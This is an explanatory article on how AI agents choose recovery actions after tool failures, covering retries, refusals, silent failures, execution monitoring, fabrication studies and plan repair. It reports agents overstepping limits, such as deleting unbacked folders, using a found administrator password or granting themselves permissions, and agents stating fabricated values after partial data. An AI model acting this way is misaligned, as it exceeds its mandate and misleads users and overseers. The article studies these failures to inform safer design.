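# How AI agents choose recovery actions after tool failures and blocked plans

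## What can an agent do when a step fails?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools and using the results to choose its next call. Examples include coding assistants and agents that book travel, query databases or file documents. Their tools fail often, usually for ordinary reasons such as an overloaded server, a moved file, a date in the wrong format or an account without access to a folder. What the agent does next is its *recovery action*, which includes stopping and reporting the problem as well as trying again. Most recovery actions are routine, but a few do more harm than the original failure, as when an agent that cannot move some folders deletes them instead.

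### How a failure reaches the model

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer lists the available operations, the model outputs a structured request for one of them (a *tool call*), and separate code runs the operation. The *host*, which many developers call a harness, is the program that runs the model and handles its tool calls.

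Suppose an employee asks an agent to upload a quarterly report to the folder `board-papers` on a company's document server. The work then goes round a loop:

1. The host sends the model the employee's request, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model replies with a tool call, here a request to run `upload_file` with the location of the report, the folder and a date.
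3. The host checks the call against its rules, and then runs it, refuses it or asks the employee for approval.
4. The host adds the outcome to the conversation as text.
5. The model reads the longer conversation and either issues another call or answers in plain words, which ends the loop.

A small job may take only a few rounds. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which an agent fixes failing software tests in four rounds: it runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports the result. Developers who use Anthropic's kit can cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but there is no cap by default, so an agent can keep repeating a call that will never work for a long time.

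*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design rules for hosts, treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". One of its rules is that every call, including a failed one, gets exactly one result, which is all the model has to go on. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), a tool failure reaches the model only as text inside the conversation, and "nothing else happens". If the host refuses a call, the model gets a rejection message where the tool's output would have been. A broken server and a forbidden folder can therefore look much alike to the model, since both appear as a line or two of text in the same place.

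Sometimes the error message never reaches the model. Many hosts connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. According to MCP's *Errors* page, the model can read a tool error and recover from it, but it never sees a protocol error. A clarification to the MCP specification reclassifies bad arguments as tool errors, using the example of a model that tries to book a flight for a past date. The model can choose a new date only if it sees the error. The message can also be wrong. One of the corner cases Joshi lists is a host that reports a file read as "not run" when it did run.

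### Four failures in one upload

The agent's first attempt to upload the report returns `Request timed out after 30 seconds`. A timeout is usually a *transient* fault, which may clear if the agent repeats the same call. But a timeout alone does not show that the upload failed, because the server may have stored the file and lost only the confirmation. Woo and colleagues make this point about any call with side effects. The agent should first list the contents of the folder, and upload again only if the report is missing. It could repeat a timed-out search without checking, since searching twice changes nothing.

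The report is missing, so the agent tries again and gets `Invalid date '30/09/2026': expected YYYY-MM-DD`. This fault is *persistent*, meaning that the same call will fail the same way every time. The agent can fix it by rewriting the date as `2026-09-30`. Other persistent faults can't be fixed by changing the call. If the company had shut down the upload service, for example, the agent would need a different way to deliver the file.

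Once the date is corrected, the server returns `403 Forbidden: account report-agent may not write to board-papers`. Nothing is broken this time, but retrying is still useless because the server is enforcing somebody's decision about who may write to that folder. A failure caused by a rule or a missing permission is a *refusal*, whereas a *fault* is caused by something broken or unavailable, which can include a badly formed call. The agent should stop trying to write to the folder and tell the employee that the `report-agent` account lacks access to it.

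The employee obtains the access and asks the agent to continue. This time the server returns `Upload complete`, but the original file is 4.8 megabytes and the copy on the server is only 1.1, because the connection dropped partway and the server kept the part it had received. This is a *silent failure*, a wrong or incomplete result that arrives without an error message. The agent has to check for the problem itself, for instance by comparing the two file sizes, and then send the report again. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found across 1,920 trials that agents are less likely to notice a failure when there is no explicit error.

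These distinctions can be combined. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a test that combines two of them, explicit versus implicit failures and transient versus permanent ones. One of its implicit failures is a negative stock count in an otherwise normal response. The truncated report was an implicit, transient failure, so a second upload could fix it. If the server cut every file at 1.1 megabytes, the failure would be implicit and permanent, and a second upload would only produce another fragment.

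Woo and colleagues sort errors by the action they call for. An agent should repeat the call after a transient error, change the call after an error that shows what is wrong with it, and tell the user about an error it cannot fix. They also include a class of ambiguous errors, probably large in practice, for which no single response is correct, such as a missing file or a command that ends with a non-zero exit code. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), another benchmark of unreliable tools, labels its failures by their place in the task and the recovery they need, because the same type of software error can call for different responses.

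### The possible recovery actions

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) defines eight recovery actions for a program that supervises an agent. The list below is similar, but it adds undoing earlier work and treats two of the paper's actions, refetching information that has gone stale and delivering a reduced result, as versions of other actions.

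| Recovery action | What it assumes about the failure | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the same call | The cause is temporary, and running the call twice does no harm | Duplicate files, orders or messages; endless repetition |
| Correct the call | The call was wrong, and the error shows how | A guessed value that the tool accepts and the user never meant |
| Use another tool | The tool is at fault, and the result is still permitted | New side effects; getting round a rule |
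| Repair the plan | The damage is local, and the later steps still make sense | Keeping steps that rest on a false assumption |
| Replan | The situation is no longer the one the plan was made for | Throwing away good work; steps that nobody has reviewed |
| Undo earlier work | An earlier step caused the trouble and is reversible | Erasing other people's changes; a reversal that is only partial |
| Ask a person | Somebody has the information or authority the agent lacks | Delay; approvals given without thought |
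| Stop and report | No permitted route is left, or none is worth its cost | An unfinished task; half-made changes left in place |

A retry takes little effort, but each failure makes the next retry less likely to work. In the experiments of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a transient fault clears on each retry with probability 0.5 and a persistent fault never clears. If an agent starts with even odds between the two, the chance that the fault is transient after *k* failed retries is 0.5^*k* / (0.5^*k* + 1), which is one in three after one failed retry and one in nine after three. Real outages are less regular, and an immediate retry provides less information than one made a minute later, but every failed retry is still evidence for doing something else. Suresh Babu and Agrawal therefore put a budget on recovery, with limits on attempts, time, cost and depth.

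Correcting a call is safest when the error message contains the answer, as it did with the date. If the server had returned `Field 'confidentiality' must not be empty`, the agent could have entered "public", and the upload would have succeeded with a label the employee never chose.

*Plan repair* changes the damaged part of a plan and keeps the rest, while *replanning* makes a new plan from the current situation. Suppose an agent plans to convert a report to PDF, upload it to a server and send the board a link. If the upload tool breaks, the agent can upload the file through the server's web page and keep the other steps. If the board no longer uses the server, the PDF may still be useful, but the agent needs to replan the steps that follow the conversion.

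An agent can undo its work only if it has a record of an earlier state. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent with a rollback tool. The agent is instructed to call it when recent actions repeat without progress, contradict earlier findings or rest on an assumption that now looks wrong. It then returns to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. A rollback can restore everything in a sandbox, but on a shared server it cannot take back a message that somebody has already read, and restoring yesterday's version of a folder also removes whatever colleagues have added since.

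An agent can ask the user to settle matters that no tool can, but asking has drawbacks besides delay. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically.

Stopping can also do harm. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic compares the agent to a surgeon, who should raise doubts before an operation rather than stop halfway through. If the agent stops after the truncated upload, the board finds a broken file in its folder. Yet stopping is sometimes the only correct choice, and Zhu and colleagues score it as a success in tasks where the only available path has permanently failed. Their criterion fits what may be called *honest failure*, in which the agent stops and accurately reports what it could not do.

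An agent that chooses the wrong action from the table wastes a recovery attempt. Suresh Babu and Agrawal call this a recovery mismatch, and they measured its effect on 100 tasks with injected faults. When each task allowed one recovery attempt, a supervising program that matched the action to the diagnosed cause completed 94.0% of the tasks. A program that only retried completed 85.3%, and one that always replanned completed 88.2%. The researchers designed both the faults and the program that diagnosed them, so the advantage is probably smaller where error messages are less clear.

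### Drastic actions, and why a refusal is different

An agent's *mandate* is what the user and the host's rules have authorised it to do. A recovery action is *drastic* if it destroys or exposes something, is hard to undo, or goes beyond the mandate. These conditions often occur together. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) documents a case in which a coding agent's command to move some folders failed. The agent then ran a command that deletes folders and their contents, and it erased five project directories that had no backup.

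The upload task illustrates each mark. If the server is full, the agent could delete last year's board papers to make room, which destroys them even if an administrator can later restore them. It could email the report to the board members. That damages nothing, and the employee may even have allowed it as a fallback, but the agent cannot retrieve the report from their inboxes. Or it could log in with an administrator's password that it found in a settings file. This is drastic because nobody gave the agent that account, even though the upload might do no harm and take a second to reverse.

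Approval changes only the last of the three marks. If the employee agrees to the deletion, the agent is acting within its mandate, but the papers are still gone. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should therefore take care even within the authorised scope. It should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and consider a backup or a trial run before taking one that is hard to reverse.

The kind of failure matters most when an agent is deciding whether to use another tool. If the upload tool is broken, the agent can upload the report through the web page, because the employee still wants it in the folder and nobody has objected to its being there. After the 403 message, the problem is that the agent isn't allowed to put files in `board-papers`, and switching tools doesn't change that. If the agent uses someone else's login on the web page or changes the folder's settings to get the file in, it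 does what the rule was meant to prevent.

OpenAI's rules forbid any step outside the agreed scope, even one that seems to be in the user's interest. If the task cannot go ahead within that scope, the model should notify the user and seek approval. Anthropic's constitution extends the limit to actions that the people in charge "would prohibit if asked", so the web page could still be off limits without a written rule against it. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, handles denials separately from errors. In one mode, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In the loosest mode, called YOLO, the agent adds the permission itself, and *AC4A* describes this mode as providing no security beyond a log entry.

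Some rules forbid a tool without forbidding the result. A host may forbid shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, but provide a narrow upload tool so that the agent can still upload files safely. An agent that switches to the upload tool after a rejected shell command is doing what the host's designer intended. Anthropic's documentation notes that after a denial Claude "typically attempts a different approach" or reports that it could not proceed. That approach could be a switch like this one, or it could be using the administrator's password. The switch is legitimate when the user or the host has already authorised the other route to that result, and the fact that the route works doesn't show that they have.

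Researchers disagree about whether an agent should work around a "permission denied" error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* classes it as a persistent fault, along with missing files and malformed output, and accepts a switch to another tool as a recovery. Woo and colleagues use it as their standard example of an error after which the agent should stop and tell the user. Each approach makes sense in its own context. In the first paper's sandbox, the experimenters designed an alternative path for every task, and no administrator chose to lock the file. On a company's server, the error may reflect a deliberate decision or a setting that somebody forgot to change, and the agent often cannot tell which from the message. If the agent treats a forgotten setting as a refusal, it troubles the employee with a question, but if it works around a deliberate refusal, it puts the report where someone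 had decided it should not go.

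## How can an agent tell that a step has failed?

An agent has to notice a failure before it can choose a recovery action. An error message makes this easy, but when an upload tool reports success after storing less than a quarter of the file, the agent has to compare what is in the folder with what should be there. Robotics researchers have worked on this kind of comparison since the early 1970s, because a robot that tries to push a box and misses gets no error message either. They call it *execution monitoring*, which means checking, while a plan is running, whether the rest of it can still reach the goal.

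### Comparing the world with the plan

A planning program describes each action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before the action can run, and its *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. Suppose the agent from the upload example has a four-action plan to get the quarterly report to the board. The goal is for the board to have a link to the report and for the copy in the folder to be complete.

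| Action | Preconditions | Effects | What needs the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Convert the report | The report exists | A PDF exists | Action 2 |
| 2. Upload the PDF | A PDF exists; the account may write to the folder | The folder holds a copy; the copy is complete | Action 3 needs a copy; the goal needs a complete one |
| 3. Create a link | The folder holds a copy | A link exists | Action 4 |
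| 4. Email the link | A link exists | The board has the link | The goal |

The last column shows the plan's *causal links*. Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, define a causal link as an action that produces a fact, the fact itself, and a later action that has the fact as a precondition. They treat the goal as the precondition of an imaginary last action, so goal facts have causal links too. A monitor can use the links to determine which facts matter and for how long. After the upload, for example, no remaining action requires the PDF on the employee's computer, so the monitor can ignore its disappearance.

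After executing each action, Borrajo and Veloso's monitor senses only that action's expected effects and the facts in the causal links. If everything is as expected, it continues. If a later action's effect is already true, it removes the unnecessary actions from the plan. In their example, another agent hands the robot an object, and the robot cancels its trip to fetch it. If a precondition of the remaining actions is missing, the monitor calls the planner for a new plan.

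Suppose the connection drops during action 2 and the server keeps only part of the file. The upload has then achieved only one of its two intended effects, because the file is in the folder but incomplete. A monitor that checked only the next action's preconditions would continue, since creating a link doesn't require a complete file. Actions 3 and 4 would succeed, and the board would receive a link to a broken file. A monitor that follows the causal link from the upload to the goal can catch the problem before anyone gets an email, but only if it can also observe the size of the copy.

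### Working back from the goal

*Regression* is a way of calculating which facts must hold now for the rest of the plan to succeed. It starts from the goal and goes backwards through the plan one action at a time. If *G* is the set of facts needed after an action, and the action destroys none of them, then the set needed before it is (*G* − effects) ∪ preconditions. In other words, take away what the action supplies and add what it requires. For the four-action plan, this gives:

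| Point in the plan | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| End | The board has the link; the copy is complete |
| Before action 4 | A link exists; the copy is complete |
| Before action 3 | The folder holds a copy; the copy is complete |
| Before action 2 | A PDF exists; the account may write to the folder |
| Before action 1 | The report exists; the account may write to the folder |

After the broken upload, at least one of the facts required before action 3 is false, but all those required before action 2 are still true. The agent can therefore repeat action 2, the upload, without making a new plan.

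PLANEX, one of the first execution monitors, used the same reasoning to carry out plans for a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (Fikes, 1971, *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*). The robot's planner, STRIPS, produced a sequence of actions, and PLANEX worked out which facts had to hold at each point, much as in the table above. Before each action, it checked these sets of facts, starting from the goal and working backwards. If the goal facts held, it stopped. Otherwise, it looked for the latest point in the plan whose facts held and ran the action that came next. If there was no such point, it called STRIPS to replan.

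This rule covers several kinds of surprise. Fikes works through a task in which the robot has to push three boxes together using a map with three mistakes: one box is in the wrong place, another is missing, and a closed door is marked as open. The robot first bumps into the unmapped box. The conditions for the trip still hold, so PLANEX runs the same action again with a route around the box. The robot then finds the first two boxes already side by side, so PLANEX skips the push meant to join them. At the closed door, none of the sets of conditions holds, so STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors that rejoins the original plan just before its last step.

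In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) made PLANEX more flexible by storing plans with blanks in place of particular rooms and objects. If the robot found a door locked, PLANEX could sometimes fill in a different room and repeat part of the plan. They also considered making a new plan after every action, which would have removed many of the difficulties, but judged that it would take too much computation.

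Later planners monitored more than a plan's required facts. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) reviewed seven planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, and found advanced monitoring in only three. One of them, O-Plan2, receives the plan, tables of its causal structure and a monitoring strategy, such as watching every action, watching only certain actions or reporting only at the end. If O-Plan2 has a ready response to a failure, it revises the plan itself; otherwise, it passes the failure on for replanning. SIADEX, which researchers have applied to fighting forest fires, checks an action's preconditions before it runs and its effects afterwards, as well as the timing of actions and the causal links in the plan. Human experts can also report problems the program has missed. SIADEX's responses range from repairing the plan locally to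 asking a person.

The timing of these checks matters because a fact can stop being true long before an action needs it. Reece and Tate's *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure* builds monitors from a plan's causal links to detect potential failures early, which leaves the system more time to repair them. If a colleague deleted the copy while the agent was creating the link, such a monitor could stop the agent from sending the email. Muise, McIlraith and Beck's *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* applies regression to plans that leave the order of some actions open.

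Regression is harder when some facts follow from others by rules, which planning researchers call *axioms*. In a model of an electricity network, for example, a line may count as live because it connects to another live line. Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, calculate a set of facts that guarantees success but may include more than necessary. As long as the model of the world is right, their monitor never continues with a plan that cannot work, though it may sometimes trigger replanning when the old plan would have worked.

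The simulation tests of the monitor used 10,000 runs per problem for each version of the method. Each run changed one fact at a random step. A run counted as a recovery if the changed state still met the plan's requirements at some point in the plan, so the plan could resume from there without replanning.

| Domain | Recovery, smallest problem | Recovery, largest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity network (PSR) | 71.6% | 18.9% |
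| Lift scheduling (Miconic) | 67.3% | 48.3% |
| Shifting maze (Labyrinth) | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| Optical telegraphs | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Quantum circuit layout | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| Dining philosophers | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| Stacking blocks | 24.5% | 2.2% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The rates depend heavily on how many facts are irrelevant to the plan. In the optical telegraph problems, regression showed that on average 73% of the basic facts were irrelevant to the rest of the plan. In Sokoban none were, and almost any change broke the plan. Little and Muise conclude that the monitor avoided replanning about half the time across all domains. That is more favourable than most figures in the table, although the table covers only the extremes of problem size and one version of the method. A low rate means that the old plan no longer had a point from which the monitor could safely resume,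 not that the monitor missed the change.

### What language-model agents usually lack

All these monitors rely on a formal description of every action, written by a person or worked out by a program. A language-model agent usually has no such description. The documentation for `upload_file` lists the arguments it accepts but may not describe what the folder should contain afterwards. The agent's plan, if it writes one down, is ordinary prose. Because the model chooses each call as it goes, it can change course at any step, which is close to the constant replanning that was impractical for Fikes and his colleagues. But it has no explicit list of expected effects to compare with the result, so it can only judge whether the result looks plausible.

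Agents detect visible errors much more reliably than wrong values. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested six models on multi-step tasks in which one tool call went wrong. The models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the call had succeeded, so a wrong value raised the rate by only 32 points. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters call for different responses, yet the models noticed all three at almost the same rate. An agent can recognise an error message without knowing anything about the right answer, but to notice a wrong value it has to remember something that conflicts with it, such as the size of the tank when a fuel reading is too high.

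Some silent failures involve the agent as well as the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the scientific tool collection ToolUniverse, counts a failure as silent only if nobody adequately discloses the problem to the user or agent downstream. If a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent calls them "the records" without saying that the list is incomplete, the agent has helped to make the failure silent.

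Silent failures are common in real services. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but mistaken queries to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a service. Eleven answered at least one mistaken query as if it were valid. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large. Six returned fewer records than requested without an error, and three dropped a filter because of a typing error in its value. Some APIs failed in more than one way.

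### The RetryRealistic experiment

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford studied what agents do with bad results. They built a test environment called RetryRealistic, with real files and permissions, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. It has 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls per task ranges from two to seven. Each task has a known correct answer and at least one other route to it if a tool fails. They introduced nine types of fault, each on the first call that matched a chosen target. They ran every suitable combination of task and fault three times with each of four agents, for a total of 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

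The final answers fell into three groups: correct answers, honest failures and fabrications. Answers that gave no result also counted as honest failures. A fabrication was any answer that stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, even if the agent had not made the value up. In one case an agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00" when the true figure was 48,750 dollars. It had correctly added up the rows it received, but the tool had returned only half of them, so the claim that the total covered all rows was false.

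Of the agents tested, DeepSeek-V4 did best, recovering correctly in 68% of runs and fabricating in 6%. Llama-3.1-8B did worst, recovering in 19% and fabricating in 26%. Llama-3.1-70B recovered in 33.0% of runs and fabricated in 18.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, in 62.9% of runs, but fabricated more than three times as often, in 19.0%. An agent that is good at completing tasks despite faults can therefore still be unreliable when it fails.

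Fault type explained about 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as model choice did, but together they explained only about a tenth of it.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
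| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, whereas denied permission led to honest failure in 78.1%. The true effect of partial data is probably larger, because the table includes 84 runs, out of the 307 where this fault fired, in which it changed nothing, for example because the output had only one row. The rate of correct answers after a permission error was low partly because the environment stopped agents from changing file permissions. With that block lifted, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%.

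Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail in three ways to isolate the effect of the result's content from other features of the fault. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty but valid result and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. The gap between partial data and that message varied by model, with rates of 25% and zero for DeepSeek-V4 but 37% and 33% for Llama-3.1-8B. They call the mechanism *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and builds its answer on it.

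Among runs with persistent faults, agents fabricated in 20.7% of those with at most one retry of a visibly failing call, but in only 7.0% of those with three or more. This does not show that retrying prevents fabrication. Partial data arrives as a successful response, so the agent sees no failure to retry. These runs often contain fabrication, and they raise the rate in the group with few retries. An agent that retries three times has seen an error three times and is unlikely to mistake it for data. When permission was denied or a login was required, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15% however often the agent retried. Runs with three or more retries were correct only 10.9% of the time, and most ended with the agent admitting failure.

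In 554 of the 609 runs where a call returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call would have helped.

When the researchers stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while correct recovery stayed almost the same. This seems to conflict with *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, where models trained to reason at length noticed problems 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families. But that paper compared different models, in only three pairs, rather than changing how a given model worked. It also judged noticing by what the agent wrote after the result, so it may have missed doubts that the agent didn't express.

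Telling agents to be careful made little difference to silent failures. An instruction never to invent a value lowered the overall fabrication rate to 13.7%, but the rate with partial data went from 38% to 40%. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, telling agents to check every result left their detection rate for wrong values at about 60%. An agent that believes it has all the rows has no reason to think either instruction applies.

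### Checking the answer against the tool results

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that checks agents from outside. After an error appears, a second language model reviews each step and can tell the agent to change course, for example if it keeps repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor does up to four checks:

- Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
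- If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
- For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved.
- In the remaining cases, the second model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one it was given.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once. An earlier version asked the second model only whether the answer was fabricated. That version rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct, so it was little better than chance at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

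The full monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Correct recovery rose most for the two Llama agents, by about 20 percentage points each. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its correct recovery fell by 5.7 points. The second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was stronger than any of the agents, and some of the improvement may have come from its advice. Without the last check, correct recovery was 54.7% and fabrication 13.4%.

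The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the last check it was 40.7%, no better than with no monitor. One reason is that step-by-step review starts only after an error, and in 224 of 324 runs with this fault the monitor never acted. The other is that the checks in code compare the answer only with the rows the agent received. If a tool returns half of a sales table, repeating the calculation on that half gives the same wrong total. To find the mistake, the code would need outside information, such as the number of rows in the full table.

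### Supplying the missing expectations

One way to get such information is to learn what normal results look like. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) collected the results of 400 clean runs in ToolMaze, the benchmark of explicit and implicit failures from the previous section. A program then searched these results for properties that always held, such as a positive price, a status that was one of a few words, or an end date no earlier than the start date. It found about 15,000 in under two seconds. When a new result breaks one of these properties, the agent receives a warning and a list of other tools it could try.

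On ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the warnings raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a separate check on difficult tasks, the program flagged 79.6% of silent faults and gave a false alarm on 1.4% of normal results. Warnings without the list of tools brought no measurable gain. The method is weaker on faults unlike anything in the learned properties. When Panthi and Abdelfattah tested it on faults modelled on real incidents, detection fell to 46%.

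Learned properties cannot reveal a wrong number that looks normal. Suppose a researcher asks a catalogue how many of its liver samples come from mice. The catalogue has 120 liver samples, 30 of them from mice, but it ignores the species filter and returns 120, a plausible count. Dip and colleagues catch this fault by sending extra queries. For any conditions *A* and *B*, the counts should satisfy *N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*). If the catalogue ignores *B* every time, the left side is 120 + 120 and the right side is 120, so at least one answer must be wrong.

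They then tested what agents do with this evidence. With no protection, seven openly available models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a silent fault. A warning that the count had failed the check reduced this only to 70.1%. The agents noticed the warning, since their stated confidence dropped and some mentioned it in their answers, but they still reported the number. When the prompt also allowed them to say that the count could not be determined, wrong answers fell to 18.2%, though the rate for individual models ranged from zero to 59%. The most reliable method was for the host to withhold any count that failed the check, which reduced wrong answers to 1.7% and left accuracy on tasks without a fault unchanged.

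The warnings may have worked better in ToolMaze because agents there could usually get the data from another tool. In the counting tasks, the catalogue was often the only source, so an agent that distrusted the number had nothing to replace it with.

Stronger models had the same problem. Without protection, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59 to 89% of runs with a fault. Sol, the most accurate version on tasks without a fault, had the highest rate. When the host withheld bad counts, the rate was at most 1.4% for all three.

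Withholding wrong numbers reduced correct answers from the seven open models from 16.4% to 2.4% of faulted runs, because the agents usually ended by saying that they could not determine the count. If a quarter of all tasks had a silent fault, protected agents would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Unprotected agents would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. Which is better depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

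Agents can recover from some faults when they can see the error. On nine real APIs with a mistake in the documentation, the host rejected any filter name missing from the API's published list, so a wrong name produced an error instead of failing silently. The agents could then look for the right name, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to about 70%.

Sending every call twice is simpler than Dip and colleagues' method, and it worked better in ToolMaze when a silent fault affected only the first call. Agents completed 60.4% of those tasks, compared with 47.6% under Dip and colleagues' method. But it didn't help with persistent faults, and it repeated bookings, payments and messages.

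Dip and colleagues also let the host calculate a replacement count another way. On fault types it had not been designed for, the host marked 49 wrong counts as verified. The basic check also misses some errors. If a catalogue counts every record whose text contains a similar word, its counts can all be wrong and still add up. And if the agent forgets to ask for mouse samples, the catalogue will return a correct count for the wrong query.

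## Is it better to repair a plan, start again or give up?

When a tool stops working partway through a job, an agent can repair its plan, make a new one, or stop and report that it can't finish. Planning researchers have compared repair with replanning since the early 1990s, at first mainly on how much computation each takes. Computation matters less now that a language model can write a new plan in seconds. But the old plan may still be worth keeping if somebody has approved it or arranged other work around it, and recent research tries to measure how disruptive changing it would be.

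### Does keeping the old plan save work?

Adapting an old plan is not guaranteed to be easier than making a new one. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1993) studied plans made of actions with preconditions and effects, and proved that adapting an old plan is as hard as making a new one in the worst case. This is because the old plan might be empty, and adapting an empty plan means planning from scratch.

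Trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make the problem harder still. Nebel and Koehler prove this with a family of problems in which finding some plan is easy. For each of many yes-or-no choices, the old plan contains one step that rules out "yes" and another that rules out "no", but the new goal needs at least one answer to remain open for every choice. A planner can finish quickly by dropping both steps for every choice, which leaves all the answers open. A planner that must keep as many old steps as possible drops only one step per choice. This settles every choice, and the answers must together satisfy a long list of conditions. Finding such answers is a standard *NP-complete* problem, one of a class for which no known method is fast in every case. The result holds even if the old and new goals differ by a single fact.

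Nebel and Koehler also tested three programs that reused plans. Reuse often took longer than planning from scratch, mainly because two of the programs were already efficient at making new plans. They concluded that keeping as many steps of the old plan as possible makes sense only if dropping a step has drawbacks of its own.

These proofs concern the worst case, and typical cases can be easier. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) built a repair method on an existing planner and found that it could be faster than replanning and could produce plans closer to the original. Their method looks for a similar plan, but not necessarily the most similar one, so it avoids the problem that Nebel and Koehler proved hard. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) reports that repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions in one set of delivery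 problems, while replanning changed 66.0%.

Repair still saves robots time, because they have to plan exact movements as well as the order of actions. In *I Won't Know Until I Try*, Yuan and Holladay (2026) gave a simulated robot tasks with hidden facts, such as which mugs it could move and which pens had ink. When a test result conflicted with the plan, their program removed the actions that no longer worked and looked for a short sequence of actions leading to the next one that still did. It made a new plan only if it couldn't find one. On tasks that both methods completed, repair was faster than replanning from scratch in seven of eight settings. In the hardest container task, repair took 128 seconds on average and replanning took 367. The exception was an easy task with two drawers, where repair took 181 seconds and replanning took 146.

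In six of the eight settings in that experiment, the robot carried out more actions on average with repair than with replanning, so a repaired plan can be worse even if it is quicker to find.

### Who else relies on the plan?

Fox and colleagues called the similarity between an old plan and its replacement *plan stability*, a term that *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) traces to an analogy with control theory. They measured it by counting the actions that appear in one plan but not in the other. The earlier plan was to convert the report to PDF, upload it, create a link and email the link. If the upload tool breaks and the agent uploads through the server's web page instead, it removes one action and adds another, so the count is two. If the agent keeps only the PDF conversion and publishes the file on a new board website in two actions, it removes three actions and adds two, so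 the count is five.

The argument for keeping a new plan close to the old one is that changes make work for the people and programs around the agent. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) gives three reasons to keep the differences small. Other agents may have based their own plans on the old one, so somebody has to tell them what has changed. A human supervisor may want an explanation of each change. And if the planner's knowledge of the world is incomplete, somebody may have to test the new steps before trusting them. An employee who had approved the old plan would also have to review the new steps.

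The number of changed actions is only a rough guide to how much a new plan disrupts others. Talamadupula and colleagues distinguish similarity to the old plan from *commitments*, which are results that others are counting on. An agent could change all ten of its actions and still deliver a report before the board meets, or drop only the delivery step and miss the meeting. They compared replanning from scratch, replanning for similarity and replanning for commitments on simulated warehouse tasks. A planner did worse on a given aim when it pursued a different one, so none of the three methods was a good substitute for another.

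### A price for each option

Tewari combines these costs in formulas for choosing between repair, replanning and giving up. The work is theoretical and includes no new experiments with agents. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of Tewari's investments.

The formulas give each option a payoff:

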